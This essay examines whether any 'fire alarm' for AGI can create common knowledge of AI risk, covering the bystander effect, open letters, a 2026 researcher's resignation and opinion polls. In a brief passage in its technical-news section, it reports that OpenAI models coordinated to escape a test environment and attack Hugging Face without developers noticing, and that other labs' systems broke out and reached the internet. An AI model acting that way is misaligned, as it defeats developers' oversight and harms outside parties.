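Reporting smoke is different again, because one report can protect everybody. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* treats such cases as a volunteer's dilemma, in which each bystander does best if somebody else responds. It predicts that people will hold back when they think others feel compelled to help. An article in Behavioral Scientist notes that the game assumes common knowledge, so a public alarm could give each bystander another reason to wait for someone else to respond.

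This can't easily explain the smoke experiment by itself. In equilibrium, each of three people is indifferent between reporting and staying quiet, so the burden of reporting equals the loss if nobody reports, multiplied by the chance that neither of the others does. If the burden is a quarter of that loss, each stays quiet half the time, and all three do so in one group out of eight. For all three to stay quiet in five groups out of eight, the burden would have to be about 73% of the loss. That's implausibly high for telling someone about a possible fire, unless the students thought the smoke was probably harmless.

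Responses to AI also differ in how much they depend on other people. A researcher who starts working on alignment doesn't need her colleagues to join her, and her work may be worth more while few others are doing it. If she holds back out of embarrassment, she is like Ann in the middle range of probabilities, and a stronger case or less sensitivity to embarrassment would be enough to get her to start.

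A company that pauses AI development alone falls behind its rivals and may barely reduce the danger. If every company would rather pause as long as the others do, the companies are in a coordination game, and common knowledge could be decisive for a joint pause. But if each would rather continue while the others pause, even perfect common knowledge of the danger is not enough, and they also need a way to check and enforce an agreement.

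Yudkowsky mostly addresses individuals deciding whether to work on alignment. They are the people who least need an alarm.

### Why every sign will be arguable

Yudkowsky allows that there may be smoke, meaning developments that ought to worry a careful observer, but he denies that any of them will be beyond dispute before someone has an AGI running.

Yudkowsky's case is partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these forecasts because they failed, and he grants that people have also said "fifty years" and been right. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Most people are worse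 placed to forecast than Wright or Fermi were, because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves.

Experts also judge how far away AGI is by how difficult their own work is. Yudkowsky estimates that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. But nobody pays top researchers to do what a student can do in a week, so their own work always feels hard. It may still feel hard just before AGI arrives, so researchers who wait for it to feel easy may get no warning.

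Yudkowsky suspects that confident forecasts don't come from a real model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring high on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to.

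He also cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Respondents who were asked about every task instead gave the same chance within 44 years. The gap may exaggerate how little thought respondents gave the question, because those asked about occupations had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which probably encouraged them to put the last one much later.

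The last difficulty is that people reinterpret each success. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but more about how far narrow methods could take a computer in chess. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, was a more serious sign, because its techniques looked more general. But he could not show that it meant AGI within ten years, and anyone could reply that Go too had turned out to be easier than it looked. He expected such arguments to continue until very near the end, with sceptics still pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation, an objection that few would make today.

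All this makes it very plausible that no technical result will settle the question of timing, but it doesn't follow that nothing can serve as an alarm. By Yudkowsky's own account, a siren doesn't settle whether there is a fire, and people leave anyway because they already agree on what to do when they hear one. A disputable sign could also work if people had agreed on a response beforehand. He objects that nobody has named such a sign, argued convincingly about how much time it would leave, and said which projects should start only after it appears. This objection shows that nobody had built an alarm by 2017, but not that nobody can build one.

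### Waiting, or escalating

If no alarm is coming, waiting for one is a bad plan. Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Someone with good reasons to start later would have a schedule of what to do and when. Yudkowsky suspects that most people who say "later" have no schedule and will say the same next year, as he had seen with people who planned to donate to his research institute "next year". He also expects institutions that mishandle an obvious problem to mishandle the next warning.

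He offers a test for readers who feel too uncertain to act. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on the right response. If acting feels very different in that case, your hesitation was not really about when AGI will arrive.

The test is useful, but it changes too much at once. If everyone on Earth shared your estimate, that would be some evidence that it was right. If they approved, they might also act with you, which would make a joint pause far more valuable and one more researcher's work less valuable. A cleaner test is to imagine that everyone still disagrees with you but will never find out what you did. This removes only the embarrassment, much as sitting alone did for the students in the smoke experiment.

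Grace rejects the choice between acting at once and waiting for a siren. She argues that the lack of an alarm isn't evidence of fire, so it can't by itself be a reason to act. In her experience, people who smell smoke respond gradually. One asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, a third goes to look, and they either grow more worried together or calm down. The first person to leave makes it easier for the next. This process can also go wrong, as when she and some colleagues heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she quietly looked it up on her phone.

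Grace thinks societies respond to many dangers in this way. A few scientists worried about certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference despite opposition from colleagues that lasted to the end. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that chemicals called CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them, but small groups had already been investigating the problem. Concern about climate change has also spread widely without any single event settling the matter. These are brief sketches, and Grace says she took the ozone case from a quick look at Wikipedia.

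One reader replied that such cases show people becoming concerned without an alarm, but give little evidence that they act in time. The reader's main counterexample was the international response to COVID-19, and others were the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters and the continued warming of the climate. This is a good objection to relying on gradual escalation, but it doesn't show that an alarm would have done better, because people may fail to act on a danger even when everyone openly acknowledges it. Grace herself suspects that people will manage to act together on AI too late. She disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about the remedy, since she would rather make it easier for people to voice their worries early.

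Grace's suggestions include small discussion groups, because five people can reach common knowledge more easily than five hundred. She also suggests building an alarm. People designed sirens, decided what they would mean and taught each other to leave when they sounded. Grace therefore thinks that the news that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem came closer to an alarm than AlphaGo did. Observers had to work out for themselves what AlphaGo meant, whereas a statement from a famous physicist let them worry about AI without relying on their own judgement.

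A more deliberate alarm would be a measurable threshold, backed by a respected authority and chosen before anyone has a motive to dispute it. Crossing it would call for specific organisations to take a specific precaution. The threshold wouldn't have to measure the danger accurately. Students leave a dormitory even when burnt toast sets off the alarm, because the rule is to leave whenever it sounds.

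## Whether AI news, open letters and resignations can serve as the alarm

AI companies and governments have not agreed on a threshold of that kind, so for now any alarm would have to come from an event such as a technical result, an open letter or a resignation. For the event to work as an alarm, people have to see each other noticing it, take it to mean roughly the same thing, and know what to do next. It also has to reach the people who need to act together, which for a pause in AI development means rival companies and their governments.

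### Technical news

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and people posted so many of their conversations that anyone online could see how many others were trying it. But the release didn't call for any response beyond trying it too. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that five months later, people still talked about AI mostly with astonishment. Talk of extinction spread during 2023 and then died down. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes people moving on to using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties.

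The news of 2026 was more alarming. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a handful of OpenAI's models coordinated to escape a secure test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, without OpenAI's developers noticing. Systems at Anthropic and Meta also broke out of their test environments and reached the internet. OpenAI also made a mathematical breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

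Few people dispute these events, but there is disagreement about what they mean. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, cites the break-outs as a sign that developers cannot reliably align their systems. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) thinks AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure are worth debating but considers the chance of complete extinction too low to discuss. He grants that AI is superhuman at some mathematics, but doubts that this will carry over to the intuition and creativity that AI research needs. Yudkowsky expected people to respond to every AI success with this kind of doubt.

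The break-outs did prompt OpenAI and Anthropic to take steps to pause training while they investigated, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Each company could take this obvious precaution with its own systems without settling any argument about AGI. The precaution was also brief, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

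### Three statements

Some people have tried to create common knowledge through public statements. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, notes that people find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The statement therefore aims to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take these risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used nearly the same words in October 2025 for its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which concerns AI that far outperforms all humans at almost every intellectual task. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a third statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

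| Statement | What it asks for | Prominent signers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Meta's executives |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon, former US national security adviser Susan Rice | The heads of the leading AI companies |
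| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development | Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and over 1,300 other employees | xAI |

Rival chief executives could all sign the single-sentence 2023 statement because it committed them to nothing in particular. The 2025 statement calls for a specific action, and none of the company heads who signed in 2023 is among the supporters listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

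The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a ban would require a global body to enforce it, which might be worse than the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement can first make it common knowledge that people care, and that they can work out a plan afterwards. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi sides with Alexander. The post also recounts an argument from Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

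Alexander is right that people can agree on a goal before they have a plan, but Ball's reaction shows that people understood this goal very differently. Ball read the statement as a call for unchecked global power, while many signers read it as common sense. By July 2026 Ball was working at OpenAI, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier". He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for one.

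In that letter, the signers asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes. Shared worry can't solve that problem without a way to check that rivals have paused, and the signers were asking for tools for that kind of check.

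The letter changed what some people believed about others' views. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi took the number of signatures as evidence that support was stronger than he had thought. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see a consensus across the companies.

But a list of signatures also shows who did not sign. thezvi quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the first day, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many employees may never have considered signing, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, but a reader could still conclude that nearly everyone who didn't sign disagreed. Willison discusses the letter alongside another, published shortly before it, that supported AI models anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign that one and published its own position instead. Anyone who followed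 both letters learned that the companies agreed about preparing to slow down but disagreed about who should have access to powerful models.

An unpopular letter can make it harder to speak up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. thezvi welcomed the letter at first but now thinks it was a mistake, because critics have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

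Organisers can get more people to sign an open letter by wording it vaguely. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, complained that the public would take the phrase "emerging risks" in "Pacing the Frontier" to mean the recent break-outs, while signers could privately mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. He may be right, but the signatures don't make any one danger common knowledge if the signers had different dangers in mind.

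Not everyone felt free to sign openly, either. A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. In 2024, TIME reported on an earlier letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom withheld their names. The anonymous share was about half as large in 2026, but the 2024 letter accused the companies of putting profit first. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter, and some of their employees still hid their names.

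### Warnings from people who profit

Critics often dismiss such warnings as self-serving. A company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and new rules may hurt its smaller rivals more than the company itself. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter appeared. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

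The warnings may be true despite the charge. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and an enforced slowdown would cost the companies a lot of money. But the charge makes the warnings poor alarms because, in Lewis's terms, the same warning indicates danger to people who trust the speaker and a sales pitch to people who don't.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years working on how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's staff did but kept racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

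The researcher who quit Anthropic complained that the safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher did not call the work fake. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that it would.

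By the next day the post had over 115 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about a million in two days. X shows each post's view count, so Coxon's readers could tell roughly how large the audience was, as viewers of Apple's Super Bowl commercial could. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but the figure counts views, and many people probably saw the post more than once.

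Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long called for governments to vet the most advanced systems before release. By signing "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, he, Hubinger and Coxon had all said publicly that the world might need a way to slow down. Of the three, only Coxon refused to keep building the technology in the meantime.

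Coxon's post can't have told his colleagues much they didn't know. Outsiders could also have found similar views in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. But anyone who took such talk for marketing learned something from the post, because its central claim was about other people's beliefs. Axios reports that Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested made him more believable, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Hubinger then confirmed the claim under his own name while still employed at Anthropic.

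The post may also have led people to overestimate how widely experts agree. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom worried more about everyday misuse than about extinction. Lambert says a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but he isn't sure they are a majority, and he finds many people there out of touch.

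Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face and the Navier-Stokes result made people readier to respond during 2026, and that Coxon happened to give the next warning. Publicity also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal, and Lambert suspects that advocacy groups knew in advance. The same day, the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI. Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected the post to travel so far.

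Lichtenberg adds that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. By September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built nearby, though many of them may have been more worried about electricity bills than about human extinction. He also raises a less comfortable explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, but it can make agreement look wider than it is.

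The number of views fits Lambert's explanation, that many readers were already worried and the post showed them that others were too. It also fits a response that was mostly a cascade, in which case some of the apparent shared worry was illusory.

The post was also vague about what to do, which was Forlini's (2026) main criticism in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Coxon urged researchers to "call for different conditions" without specifying them, and politicians responded in different ways. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development.

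Some of the pressure predated Coxon's post. Four days earlier, on September 4, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing development.

### What the polls measure

Before the resignation, many Americans already thought AI could end humanity, but few treated it as a pressing issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, and only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This could be pluralistic ignorance, or people may tell a survey that extinction is likely without firmly believing it, because the answer has no consequences for them.

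In Quinnipiac's poll, released three weeks after Coxon's post, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The two questions are too different to compare. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Coxon had warned about extinction, so his post could have had an effect that a question about daily life didn't measure.

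Concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023, mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If the trend continues, people may come to hear a warning about AI as a sign of the speaker's politics.

Americans agree more broadly about the pace of development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do, 47% of Americans wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

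All these polls measure people's own views. Common knowledge depends just as much on what people think everyone else would answer, and no published survey on AI risk seems to have measured that. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes closest in wording. It found that 40% of Americans called generative AI very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. But respondents were judging the risk to the average American, not guessing what the average American believes.

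A pollster could fill the gap cheaply by asking each respondent to guess how many others are concerned. If the typical guess were far below 73%, publicising the real figure might partly serve as an alarm, as the loudspeaker in San Bartolomé Quialana did by changing what people thought their neighbours believed.

People who learn that others are worried may still do nothing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while those about jobs and children had the most. The events of 2026 may have changed this.

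### Yudkowsky's prediction after nine years

Yudkowsky's claim that no alarm would sound can be read as a prediction that voicing fear of AI would stay embarrassing. That prediction has turned out largely wrong. A senior researcher at a leading company can now say that his employer's technology may kill everyone, and senators of both parties take up the subject. Some embarrassment remains, as the anonymous signatures show, and Coxon himself called the word "doom" kind of silly. The change came about as each person who spoke up made it easier for the next, rather than through any single event, which is closer to the gradual escalation that Grace described.

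In September 2025 Yudkowsky himself seemed to be relying on this process. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" and that someone eventually has to say what is happening and see how the world responds.

His claim can also mean that no event would make it common knowledge that the time to act has come, and so far none has. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, a cause Sanders was already pursuing, but the bill had not become law by early December. In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents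 but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Yudkowsky could also defend the first reading, since he expected the arguments to go on until very near the end. If AGI arrives within a few years, people will have started speaking freely roughly as late as he feared, but if it is still decades away, they will have started in good time.
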